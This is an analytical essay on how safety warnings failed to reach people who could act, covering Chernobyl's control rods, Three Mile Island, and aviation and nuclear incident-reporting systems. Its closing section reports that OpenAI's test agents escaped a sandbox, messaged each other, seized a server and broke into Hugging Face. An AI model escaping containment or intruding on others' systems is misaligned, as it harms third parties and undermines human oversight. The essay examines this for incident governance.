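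The list shows who was meant to receive the letter, but not who read it. Chernobyl NPP accepts that the managers of every RBMK plant knew the results. The letter described a small, familiar effect that had never appeared when all the rods fell together and that the designers were already dealing with. It contained no request for the plants to act. The limit of 150 rods was a proposal, and a director who wanted to adopt it would have needed the designers' approval.

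Control-room crews worked from the operating procedures, but the rod limit was not added to them before the accident. The edition for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 that Shteynberg's commission consulted dates from 1984, the year of the letter. Under the procedures, operators were to end the turbine test by pressing the emergency shutdown button. Chernobyl NPP says the crew should not have done this on the night of the accident, but had no way of knowing that.

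Secrecy played some part. The post-box numbers hid the institutes' identities, and other warnings stayed in channels that operators could not see. In May 1983, months before the tests, Samoilov judged the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants extremely dangerous in an internal KGB paper, *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (1983). In August 1984 Turko, in *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko* (1984), told the KGB office in Pripyat, the town beside the plant, that specialists had doubts about Chernobyl's reactors, including missing protective layers and other structural flaws.

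Secrecy had stopped the findings from Leningrad at the boundary between the ministries, but the rod letter crossed it. The information was then lost between the director's office and the control room, and nobody was responsible for checking that it arrived. The IAEA's advisers noted that nobody followed up on whatever information had gone out.

### What the Soviet delegation left out in Vienna

Less than six weeks after the explosion, the Soviet authorities announced changes to the remaining RBMKs. They required all rods except the shortened ones to be at least 1.2 m into the core, raised the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30, and ordered extra absorbers for the core. Lowering a rod by 1.2 m removed nearly all the water beneath its graphite, so the engineers who chose that distance almost certainly knew which flaw they were correcting.

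From 25 to 29 August 1986, Soviet scientists explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign experts at a meeting in Vienna. They attributed it to an extremely improbable combination of violations by the staff and did not mention that the control rods could add reactivity. Time reported that the Soviet Union had admitted its operators were responsible, and quoted the phrase "loss of a sense of danger" from the official report.

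The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) praised the Soviet presentation as "frank and open". It attributed the failed shutdown to the crew's withdrawal of almost all the rods, which left the reactor unable to stop quickly. It also said that the rules in force at the time required at least 30 rods in the core and restricted running below 700 MW of heat. But 30 became the absolute minimum only after the accident, although the old procedures did ask for 26 to 30 in steady running at full power. The 700 MW rule had not existed. In their 1992 report, the IAEA's advisers said they had taken that rule from oral statements by Soviet experts in the week after the meeting. The experts may have confused new rules with old ones or meant to mislead, but either way the crew appeared to have broken more rules than they had.

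The omission is well documented. Shteynberg's commission found that reports to the government had identified some of the reactor's defects by early June, and that the papers for Vienna left them out. The evidence for the motive is testimony. Kopchinsky and Steynberg (2011), in *Чернобыль* (*Chernobyl*), write that the highest party bodies approved the decision to blame the staff, and that the report to the IAEA carried it out. Georgy Kopchinsky worked on nuclear power in the party's Central Committee in 1986, so he was well placed to know. Nikolai Steynberg (also spelled Shteynberg) led the 1990–91 commission. Both had started their careers at Chernobyl and dedicated their book to its staff and the people of Pripyat, so they had a personal interest in the matter. Chernobyl NPP gives a similar account, that the leaders wanted a cause that did not cast doubt on Soviet engineering. The case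 for prestige as a motive is much stronger here than for 1984.

Foreign analysts brought the effect into the open. Using the data released in Vienna, some of them found that steam alone could not easily reproduce the surge the Soviet scientists had described, and they suggested the rods as another source of reactivity. By October 1986 the Kurchatov Institute had reached the same view. In its report, it still gave the violations as the primary cause but concluded that only an explanation involving the rods' graphite fitted the data.

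Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect to an international audience at another Vienna conference, in the autumn of 1987, but their paper kept to the official account of the causes. The IAEA's advisers fully recognized the effect's importance only in November 1992, in the report that reprinted the Shteynberg commission's findings. They called it "reprehensible" that the designers had known of the defect for so long without removing it, and said that their 1986 account would have been different if they had heard about the rods.

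One of the advisers' corrections concerned a safety system that the crew had switched off, which would have shut down the reactor automatically when the turbine stopped. In 1986 they wrote that this system would have saved the reactor. In 1992 they thought that it might well have destroyed the reactor a little earlier, because it would have dropped the same rods.

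## Would openness have prevented Chernobyl? The test of Three Mile Island

To say that secrecy caused the Chernobyl accident is to make four claims:

1. People in the Soviet nuclear industry knew that an emergency shutdown could raise an RBMK's power.
2. They did not tell the operators.
3. The operators would have acted differently if they had known.
4. The reactor would then have survived.

The Ignalina measurements and the letter that followed them largely establish that the institutes knew what the operators did not. It is harder to judge what the operators would have done with that knowledge, and two well-informed parties read the evidence differently. The 1992 report by the IAEA's advisers put much of the blame on weak regulation and poor safety analysis. Dyatlov, the senior officer in the control room that night, attacked the report in a second article, which NEI published in September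 1995. He thought that Soviet nuclear officials had made an explosion inevitable by ignoring faults they knew about.

### How much the insiders knew

The institutes knew of the rods' effect but not its full size. Dyatlov thought they knew more about the effect of steam. He wrote that V. Ivanov of the Kurchatov Institute had worked out its true size several years before Chernobyl, but that the administration neither believed him nor checked. After the Leningrad accident, he added, the ministry's scientific council had decided that steam should add no more than 0.5% to reactivity, roughly one β. It actually added 2.5% to 3%.

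Dyatlov also listed three recommendations from a 1976 commission: reduce the steam effect, redesign the control rods and install a faster shutdown system. The passages of the 1976 ministry resolution that the IAEA reprinted cover the steam effect and the faster shutdown system but not the rods, so the 1976 date for the rod recommendation rests on Dyatlov's account.

Better evidence comes from just after the explosion. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research on RBMK safety, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov. He blamed the design of the core, including the control rods and the steam feedback, rather than the operators. He reached this conclusion within five days, which suggests that he already understood most of the problem.

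The plants had evidence too. In 1987 Volkov described unusual alarms that had followed emergency shutdowns. According to Dyatlov, the staff dismissed them as spurious because the power recorder was too slow to catch a brief surge. On 26 April 1986 the same alarms came on three seconds after the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. If the designers had told the plants that inserting the control rods could cause a surge, the staff might have recognised the earlier alarms and reported real surges to the institutes, giving the designers information they lacked.

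### What a warned crew would have done

The designers' 1984 letter would not have helped much even if every operator had read it, because it was reassuring and proposed too weak a limit. A useful warning would have been a line in the operating procedures explaining that the emergency button could raise the power when too few rods were in the core.

There is a fair case that the crew would have heeded a warning. Dyatlov wrote that they calmly pressed the button to shut the reactor down at the end of the work, and he cited two other witnesses who agreed. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why they pressed it, but found that no instrument reading beforehand had required action. So the crew were probably not reacting to an emergency and had time to do something else. They were also not unusually reckless. A Soviet psychological laboratory compared Chernobyl's staff with those of other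 nuclear plants, and the commission summarized its findings by saying the staff there were no better and no worse.

But a warned crew would still have lacked a gauge for the reactivity margin. The IAEA's advisers thought the operator probably did not know the margin during the critical part of the test. At low power, with the systems that used detectors inside the core switched off, he had to rely largely on experience and might have to make up to 1,000 control movements an hour. Dyatlov accepted that the crew had let the margin fall seven rods below the limit, but said they had no means of observing it. They did know that they had withdrawn nearly all the rods, and a warning might have made that alarming.

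The advisers were more critical of the crew. They had coined the phrase "safety culture" in 1986 for the attitudes and rules that make safety an organisation's first concern, and they thought Chernobyl lacked one. The crew had left the emergency cooling system off for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power, which was not part of the test plan. The advisers also faulted the crew for running the test at 200 MW of heat instead of the planned 700.

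Dyatlov replied that he had stayed at 200 MW because it was enough. He had written 700 MW into the plan himself, because a check on the safety valves needed more steam. If the advisers were right, the crew might have ignored another rule. Still, someone who bends a limit he believes is there to keep the power evenly spread would not necessarily ignore a warning that the shutdown button could destroy the reactor. A clear warning would probably have changed what the crew did.

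### Whether the reactor would have survived

A warning would also have had to take effect early enough. Shteynberg's commission concluded that any emergency shutdown, manual or automatic, would have damaged the core from about 00:30, nearly an hour before the crew pressed the button, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If the crew had remembered the danger only when the test ended, they would have had no approved way to stop the reactor. They might have lowered the rods a few at a time, or first raised the shortened rods into the core from below, but we can only guess whether either would have worked. It would have been much safer not to withdraw so many rods to revive the reactor after its power collapsed.

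The IAEA's advisers also doubted that the control rods were the only danger. They wrote that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could just as well have started an almost identical accident, and asked whether it mattered which weakness had been the cause. It matters a good deal to the case against secrecy, because one sentence in the procedures might have saved the reactor if the rods were decisive, but if steam alone could have destroyed it that night, it needed a different core design.

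Dyatlov was sure that the emergency shutdown, which inserted the control rods, caused the explosion rather than just contributing to it. He rejected the theory that the pumps were to blame, because the flow of water fell by only 10% in the 36 seconds before the operators pressed the shutdown button, and the automatic controls coped. He also argued that a burst channel would have lowered reactivity by adding water to the core and cooling the graphite. Shteynberg's commission agreed with him about the pumps. The pumps' designers had found no sign that they failed before the surge, and calculations by Soviet and American experts showed that the steam had added very little reactivity by then.

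But the commission also reported that a large enough leak of cooling water from the reactor in that condition could have caused an equally serious accident. Dyatlov did not dispute the general point, since he thought an RBMK could explode after a steam line burst or in the worst accident its designers had planned for.

He also calculated how little the crew had contributed to the steam feedback. According to a 1993 article he cited, a change of 25 rods in the margin altered the effect of steam by 0.5%. Seven missing rods would therefore have added 7 × 0.5 ÷ 25, or 0.14%, to an existing effect of 2.5% to 3%, an increase of about a twentieth. The commission's figures for RBMKs running at their normal margin support him.

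But this leaves out the emergency shutdown, which depended far more on the margin. The missing rods had little effect on the steam, but they may have determined what happened when the operators pressed the shutdown button.

Openness with the operators would therefore probably have prevented the explosion of 26 April 1986, provided that the warning gave the reason and the crew remembered it before they withdrew the rods. It would not have made the RBMK safe, because operators could not redesign the fuel or install a faster shutdown system.

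### Whether better regulation would have done more

The IAEA's advisers put more weight on independent review. They judged that it would surely have exposed the faults in the design, and that a rule requiring independent approval of changes would have done much to prevent the accident. The Soviet regulator lacked the independence and the powers to enforce such a rule.

Chernobyl's managers treated the test as an electrical matter, and the regulations did not require approval from the reactor's chief designer, the scientific manager or the regulator. Shteynberg's commission thought that all three, and the plant's general designer, should have had to approve tests of this kind. Without such a rule, the two institutes that knew about the control rods' defect never had to review a plan that ended with inserting them. An approval rule could have put the plan in front of people who knew about the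 defect without anything being published, so even a state that kept its reactors secret could have adopted one.

That makes regulation look like a better remedy than openness, but its value depends on who does the reviewing. Dyatlov said that three Soviet experts who advised the IAEA on its 1992 report had ignored warnings before the accident. One was Cherkashov, who had signed the 1984 letter. Dyatlov was not a neutral judge of these men, but a review by officials who had helped to make the original decisions would not have been truly independent.

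Openness might have brought in reviewers with no stake in the reactor's design. Foreign analysts had worked from incomplete descriptions of the reactor until they received Soviet data in August 1986, and within months they suspected the control rods. Someone abroad might have found the fault if the data had been available ten years earlier, but without an explosion to explain, they would have had little reason to look.

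### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry offers a test of that hope. Its civilian reactors were not state secrets, and several separate organisations could examine them.

Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and Three Mile Island 2, in Pennsylvania, both had Babcock & Wilcox reactors, which use high pressure to keep the cooling water liquid. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, regulates the pressure, and a relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high. Operators judged how much water was in the system from the level in this tank, but that level is misleading when the valve sticks open. The pressure falls, water near the fuel starts to boil, and the steam pushes other water up into the tank, so the level rises while the reactor is losing water.

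This happened at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977. The operators saw the level rising and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. But the reactor was running at only 9% power, and after about 20 minutes the operators closed a second valve behind the stuck one. Nobody was hurt and the fuel was undamaged.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, proposed on 1 November 1977 that the company tell its customers when operators could safely reduce the emergency cooling flow. On 9 February 1978 Bert Dunn, a more senior colleague who ran the group that analysed emergency cooling, took up the question in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He told the company's licensing manager of a "serious concern" that operators might stop the pumps too early after a leak, and explained that they had to keep the full flow going until it could make up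 for the heat from the reactor.

The manager whose group would have sent the instruction worried that continued pumping might fill the pressuriser completely, so on 3 August 1978 he asked another group to settle the point. He was still waiting for the answer, and the instruction had not gone out, on 28 March 1979, when the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 2 with the reactor running at nearly full power. Again the operators saw the pressuriser level rise and cut the emergency flow, and this time more than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve. About half the core melted, although little radioactive material escaped.

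President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It concluded that a warning by a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, 13 months before the accident, "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times before at plants with the company's reactors. Babcock & Wilcox had not told its customers about these failures or highlighted them in its operator training.

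An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer, had also questioned how operators would respond to such a leak, which shows that people outside the manufacturer could find the problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, had investigated Davis-Besse, and one of its officials had pointed out the likely mistake in January 1978, but the NRC did not alert the plants either. The President's Commission found that the NRC and the manufacturer had both disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions.

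Before the Three Mile Island accident, a US federal rule known as Part 21 required companies that supplied nuclear plants to tell the NRC about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC did not examine whether Babcock & Wilcox had complied until after the accident. According to the NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (1980), the investigation ran from 25 October to 26 November 1979, and its status was still pending when the investigators reported.

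The regulator was also slow to follow up on what the company had known. In July 1979 Commissioner John Ahearne asked his staff about two newspaper articles suggesting that the company's internal analyses of Davis-Besse contained information that could have mattered had it reached operators in time. Denton (1980) answered the last of Ahearne's questions the following January, in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*.

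Three Mile Island shows that an industry without state secrecy can fail to pass on a warning in much the same way as the Soviet one did. It does not show that openness would have been useless at Chernobyl. The instruction that Kelly and Dunn wanted never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, so the accident is not evidence of how operators behave once warned. If anything, the commission's finding that the warning could have prevented the accident supports the view that a warning would have helped Chernobyl's crew.

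The Soviet Union could also have learned from Three Mile Island, whose lessons were public from 1979, including the need to study operating experience and train operators better. But in the foreword to the 1992 report, the IAEA's director general wrote that Chernobyl had shown that the Soviet Union had not acted on those lessons.

### Secrecy that nobody intends

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of loss "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Managers had kept approving launches even though engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years. Vaughan argued that the way an organisation divides its work can hide information, and especially its meaning, without anyone deciding to conceal it. Specialists understand their own part of the problem. Their reports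 get shorter and more confident as they pass up the hierarchy, and the regulator sees mostly what the organisation gives it.

Babcock & Wilcox fits this description well. Dunn's group understood emergency cooling, another group dealt with customers, a third had to answer the question about the pressuriser, and the licensing section dealt with the NRC. Each could believe the matter was being handled. The company's silence about the nine stuck valves fits less well, since a manufacturer may have its own reasons not to publicise failures.

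Structural secrecy also describes what happened to the Ignalina result better than deliberate secrecy does, but deliberate secrecy fits the Leningrad accident better. It explains why the other plants could not learn from that accident and why nobody outside a small circle could check the designers' reasoning. It does not explain why people inside that circle did so little with what they knew.

The idea of structural secrecy could become an excuse, because blaming the structure for a lost warning can leave nobody responsible. Part 21 was meant to prevent this by giving companies and their responsible officers a duty to report. The Kemeny commission took a similar view of the remedy in *A Warning*, which closes the overview of its report. It thought many of the technical improvements proposed after Three Mile Island seemed appropriate but missed the basic problem, which lay in organisations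 and their procedures.

### What a warning needs

A warning has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. Dunn could analyse the danger but not instruct the plants, and Chernobyl's director could not adopt the designers' limit on his own. Control-room operators have little authority over a reactor's design, but they can decide within seconds whether to withdraw a rod or stop a pump. The best argument for telling them is that they may be the only people who can act on a warning without asking permission.

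Someone must also work out what the warning means. The Soviet designers had not done this for the rods, but Dunn had done it for the pumps. He warned his company that the same sequence at full power could uncover the fuel, as happened 13 months later. His memo shows that a good analysis can still fail if it reaches only people who are waiting for one another to act.

Finally, someone must have the power to require repairs. The chief designer's institute could propose new control rods year after year and leave the old ones in place, because no regulator was strong enough to stop the reactors. The NRC had the power to close plants, and within weeks of Three Mile Island it shut down other reactors of the same make. The Soviet authorities could have restricted the withdrawal of control rods at any time after the Ignalina tests, but did so only after the Chernobyl explosion.

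## Reporting systems that protect names and share lessons

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

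Nobody had tried to hide the near miss. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines' pilots. NASA later built one. Connell, a former director of that system, told AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, that United had also informed the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which "didn't know what to do with the information".

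### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

In spring 1975 the FAA invited pilots and others to send it safety reports. According to Connell, it had received none after six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. A pilot who reported his own mistake would have been admitting it to the agency that could suspend his licence.

The FAA asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect and analyse the reports. The FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976. It received about 400 reports a month at first, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

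The increase from no reports to 400 a month is good evidence that people report more when the recipient can't punish them. It doesn't separate the effect of NASA's independence from that of the immunity, since the two seem to have been introduced at the same time.

### What the immunity covers

The current rules are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and they protect reporters in two ways. First, the FAA will not ask NASA for a report that could identify anyone, or use a report to punish anyone. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

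- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years; and
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who deliberately broke a rule can therefore report it without giving the FAA evidence, but the FAA won't waive the penalty if it finds out some other way. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA passes accident reports, with names attached, to the FAA and the accident investigators, and sends reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

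An equivalent Soviet rule would not have protected the Leningrad crew, because their restart ended in an accident. If any crew had earlier restarted a reactor with too few rods in the core and avoided an accident, the rule might have led them to report it.

Each report form in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has a strip at the top with the reporter's name and address. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details from the report and destroys the original. The returned strip is the only proof that a pilot filed a report, and the pilot can produce it if the FAA brings a case. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

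By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. Its analysts had issued over 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends each alert to an organisation that can.

### Hiding a name and hiding a lesson

NASA's alerts identify the place and the equipment but not the pilot, so the organisation responsible can fix a problem without knowing who noticed it. In 2023 one alert concerned an area of pavement at Los Angeles airport that crews could mistake for a usable taxiway, although it was marked with a painted X. The airport agreed to make the X larger and move it. Another alert concerned a holding pattern that had different directions on a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers, and the FAA agreed to correct the charts.

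The ministry that investigated the Leningrad incident did almost the reverse. It reprimanded the crew and gave a faulty tube as the official cause. Chernobyl's operators did not need anyone's name, but they needed to know how the crew had restarted the reactor.

Sharing lessons without revealing names is harder in a small industry. An airline crew is easy to disguise among thousands of flights a day. But RBMKs operated at only five sites, so a useful account of the Leningrad accident would have revealed the plant, and probably the shift, to anyone who worked on these reactors. Removing names offers little protection in such an industry, so people who report incidents depend more on a promise that nobody will punish them.

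Anonymity also makes reports harder to check. Once NASA has destroyed the original, nobody can ask the reporter for more information. The public can search the edited accounts in NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, but the agency states there that it does not verify them. A report is a good reason to inspect a taxiway, but it is weak evidence of how often pilots take wrong turns there.

Britain started a similar system in 1982 and Canada in 1985, and NASA now runs one for American railways. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended adverse event reporting and legal protection for outside evaluators, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted way of collecting near misses in AI.

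### What nuclear plants must report and what they share by choice

Operators of American nuclear plants must report events such as shutdowns and departures from technical specifications to the NRC. The reports name the plant, and anyone can read them. The NRC's staff look for problems that could occur elsewhere and alert the other plants. They can send an information notice, which describes the problem and requires no reply, or a bulletin, which requests action and generally requires a written response. The designers' 1984 letter about the RBMK's control rods was at best equivalent to an information notice.

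American utilities also run a private system through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up after Three Mile Island. Its staff collect accounts of events, including candid comments from plant employees, and pick out those that matter to other plants. They send reports on these events to the member companies, some other firms in the industry and the NRC, on condition that nobody passes them on without INPO's consent.

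INPO also evaluates each plant about every 17 months. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, describes how the NRC handled these evaluations. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read them and record that they had done so, but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. A plant could therefore speak frankly to INPO without creating evidence against itself. The inspectors also had to check that the utility had reported every significant safety issue directly to the NRC, so a plant could not use INPO to keep a serious fault from the regulator.

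The private system was sometimes faster. In June 1989, maintenance staff responding to a ground fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina put a cable in the wrong place. Two pumps that circulated water through the reactor lost power, and the operators shut the reactor down. INPO sent its members a report on 27 September. NRC staff decided in December that the industry needed a warning, then dropped their draft when they found that INPO had already warned its members.

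GAO found that the NRC had done this about 12 times in two years, while issuing about 90 notices a year. The plants had the warning, but people living nearby did not. They could read their plant's report of an event, but they could not learn that the NRC considered the same problem a possible danger at other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had covered the subject. This would have duplicated some work but exposed none of INPO's candid material.

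### Sharing across borders

In May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members exchange event reports and send teams to review one another's plants, and they keep the detailed results among themselves. Because the members are the operators, one RBMK plant can learn from another without asking a ministry for the file. But WANO has no legal power to make a member report.

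Governments share reports through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, run by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, an OECD body. National coordinators submit analyses of events and the lessons learned from them. Only authorised people in the participating countries can read the full reports, but the two agencies publish periodic summaries. The IAEA joined the system in 1983, the year of the Ignalina tests. A government can leave out a weakness it does not want to report.

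| System | Who reports | Protection | Who analyses the reports | Who receives the lesson | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | Names removed; penalties waived on conditions | NASA | Organisations able to fix the problem; aviation at large | Edited accounts, a newsletter and studies |
| NRC event reports | Plant operators, by law | None for the plant | NRC | All plants concerned | Event reports, notices and bulletins |
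| INPO event reports | Member companies and their staff | Reports stay within the industry and the NRC | INPO | Members, some other firms, the NRC | Nothing |
| WANO | Operators worldwide | Detailed reports stay among members | WANO and its members | Members | General information |
| IAEA system | Governments, through coordinators | Restricted access | National experts and the two agencies | Participating countries | Periodic summaries |

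### What a single plant can't see

Serious precursors are rare, so a single plant may run for decades without one. Pooling experience across plants makes it more likely that there will be one to learn from. Suppose, for illustration, that each reactor of a certain design has 0.02 precursors a year, or one every 50 years on average. Over five years, a site with four reactors accumulates 4 × 5 = 20 reactor-years and can expect 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 precursors. If the events are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^−0.4, or 33%. A fleet of 14 reactors accumulates 70 reactor-years and can expect 1.4 precursors, so its chance is 1 − e^−1.4, or 75%.

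| Over five years | Four-reactor site | Fleet of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected precursors | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Chance of at least one | 33% | 75% |
| Chance of at least two | 6% | 41% |

The last row may matter more than the one above it. Engineers can dismiss one odd event as bad luck or a bad tube, but that is harder to do after a second at another plant. A single site will almost never have a second event within five years.

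Removing the plant's name from a report changes none of these figures, but withholding reports does. If plants shared only half of their precursors, the expected number shared across the fleet would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and the chance of at least one being shared would fall to 50%. A report with a false cause is worse than a missing one, because the event's lesson is lost either way and the false cause may also send engineers to look in the wrong place.

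The calculation assumes that what happens at one reactor is relevant to the others. This was largely true of the RBMKs, which shared the same basic control rod design. It is less true of a fleet of different makes, where many reports will concern equipment the reader doesn't have.

### The fight over INPO's reports

The industry's case for secrecy, as INPO officials explained it to GAO, was that plants would be less open with INPO if its reports became public. They said a utility that feared for its finances and reputation would turn defensive, and might do only what the rules required instead of aiming higher. They also thought publication would make INPO a kind of regulator.

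The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, wanted the reports released. It asked the regulator for documents in 1982, and NRC (1982) identified two series of INPO event reports in the agency's files. Another request in 1984 led to years of litigation, which ended when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992).

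The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to federal records, with nine exemptions. The fourth covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since 1974 the court had treated information as confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or cause the provider substantial competitive harm.

The first of these led to a factual dispute about whether the industry would stop cooperating. In March 1990 a district court decided that the NRC would work less well if it couldn't keep its promise to INPO. In April 1991 a panel of the D.C. Circuit disagreed, finding no basis in the record to expect significant harm to the NRC's work. The full court then set aside the panel's judgment and reheard the case.

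On 21 August 1992 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority kept the old test for information that the government requires, but held that information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider does not customarily release it to the public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993.

Under the new test, no one had to establish whether publication would stop the plants from reporting. The industry only had to show that it normally kept such reports private. This rule is generous because consistently withholding safety reports makes it easier for an industry to keep them secret.

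The outcome was still tolerable for nuclear power because the plants' mandatory reports made the facts of reportable events public. INPO could withhold only its analysis. Without such a reporting duty, the same rule could keep both the facts and the analysis from the public.

The FAA has since chosen a similar compromise for a different programme, in which the government and the aviation industry study hazards together. According to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, an FAA order proposed in August 2025 and now final generally exempts information that participants volunteer from freedom-of-information requests. The order does not protect information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. The FAA may publish findings with the names removed, but the order does not appear to require this.

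### Do these systems prevent accidents?

It is fairly easy to show that reports lead to fixes. NASA credits its system with "considerable" input to a 1981 rule that bars non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. It also says the system played a part in the origins of collision-warning equipment and in the training that teaches crews to question one another. These are NASA's own claims, but the smaller fixes, such as the one at Los Angeles, are supported by replies from the organisations that made them.

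It is much harder to show that accidents fell as a result. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". In 2025 it was asking pilots how effective the system was, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

The accident figures are encouraging, but they don't prove that reporting systems prevent accidents. Daleo, in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*, reported that American civil aviation had 6.6 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 and 4.5 in 2024. ASRS had already been running for 34 years by 2010, and aircraft, navigation and training improved as well. Nuclear power's record is hard to interpret for the same reason. No American power reactor core has melted since Three Mile Island, but the utilities founded INPO while regulators were also changing the rules, equipment and operator training.

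The number of reports does not measure danger either, since a safer airline may file more of them than a dangerous one. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025 and attributed the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. ACSF (2026), an American air-charter safety foundation, reviewed three years of protected reports and found that altitude deviations and aircraft coming too close to each other consistently made up about 32% of them. It concluded that the data could help identify where risk was concentrated but could not yet measure how much risk had changed.

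A good reporting system also can't make anyone act on its reports. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (UA.News, 2026) describes a review by the US National Academies, which found that the FAA and the Army had not done enough to identify and address recurring collision risks there. Among other changes after the crash, the FAA restricted helicopter traffic near Reagan National Airport.

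Davis-Besse, where the 1977 near miss happened, is another example. In 1979 the NRC identified a weakness in the system that feeds water to the plant's steam generators and recommended a third backup pump. It then gave the utility time to study alternatives. In the mid-1980s, before anyone had installed the pump, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the whole system.

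## How the AI incidents of 2026 were found, disclosed and acted on

In 2026, AI developers had no shared system for reporting incidents like NASA's for pilots or INPO's for nuclear plants. When their agents broke into other organisations' computers, the news came out piecemeal, through victims, journalists, governments, outside researchers and the developers themselves. Some incidents became public within days, but one took at least seven months. Many of the later discoveries followed from a break-in in July by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

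### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and relied on a sandbox to contain them. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they used these to get into Hugging Face's live systems in search of the answers to their test.

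Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not identify who owned the system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in their own research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI therefore learned from Hugging Face that it was responsible for the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

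The August report also revealed that OpenAI had received several warnings:

- **8 May.** An agent whose task needed files from the internet tried to break out through the software server and failed.
- **12–13 May.** Agents began leaving one another messages on the server.
- **26 May.** Agents reached the internet through the server. At about this time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.
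- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July.** After the server crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the known holes and reported the flaw to the server's maker.
- **7 July.** The tests resumed. A day later agents were on the internet again, through a different flaw.

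The takeover that staff found on 5 July was a precursor, showing that the agents would seize the server if it helped them with a task. Staff responded by repairing the server. They did not deal with the agents' behaviour, nor with the test's impossible tasks, which OpenAI later counted among the causes. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating. The Soviet changes after Leningrad were similarly limited, since they dealt with uneven power but not with the slow shutdown or the steam feedback.

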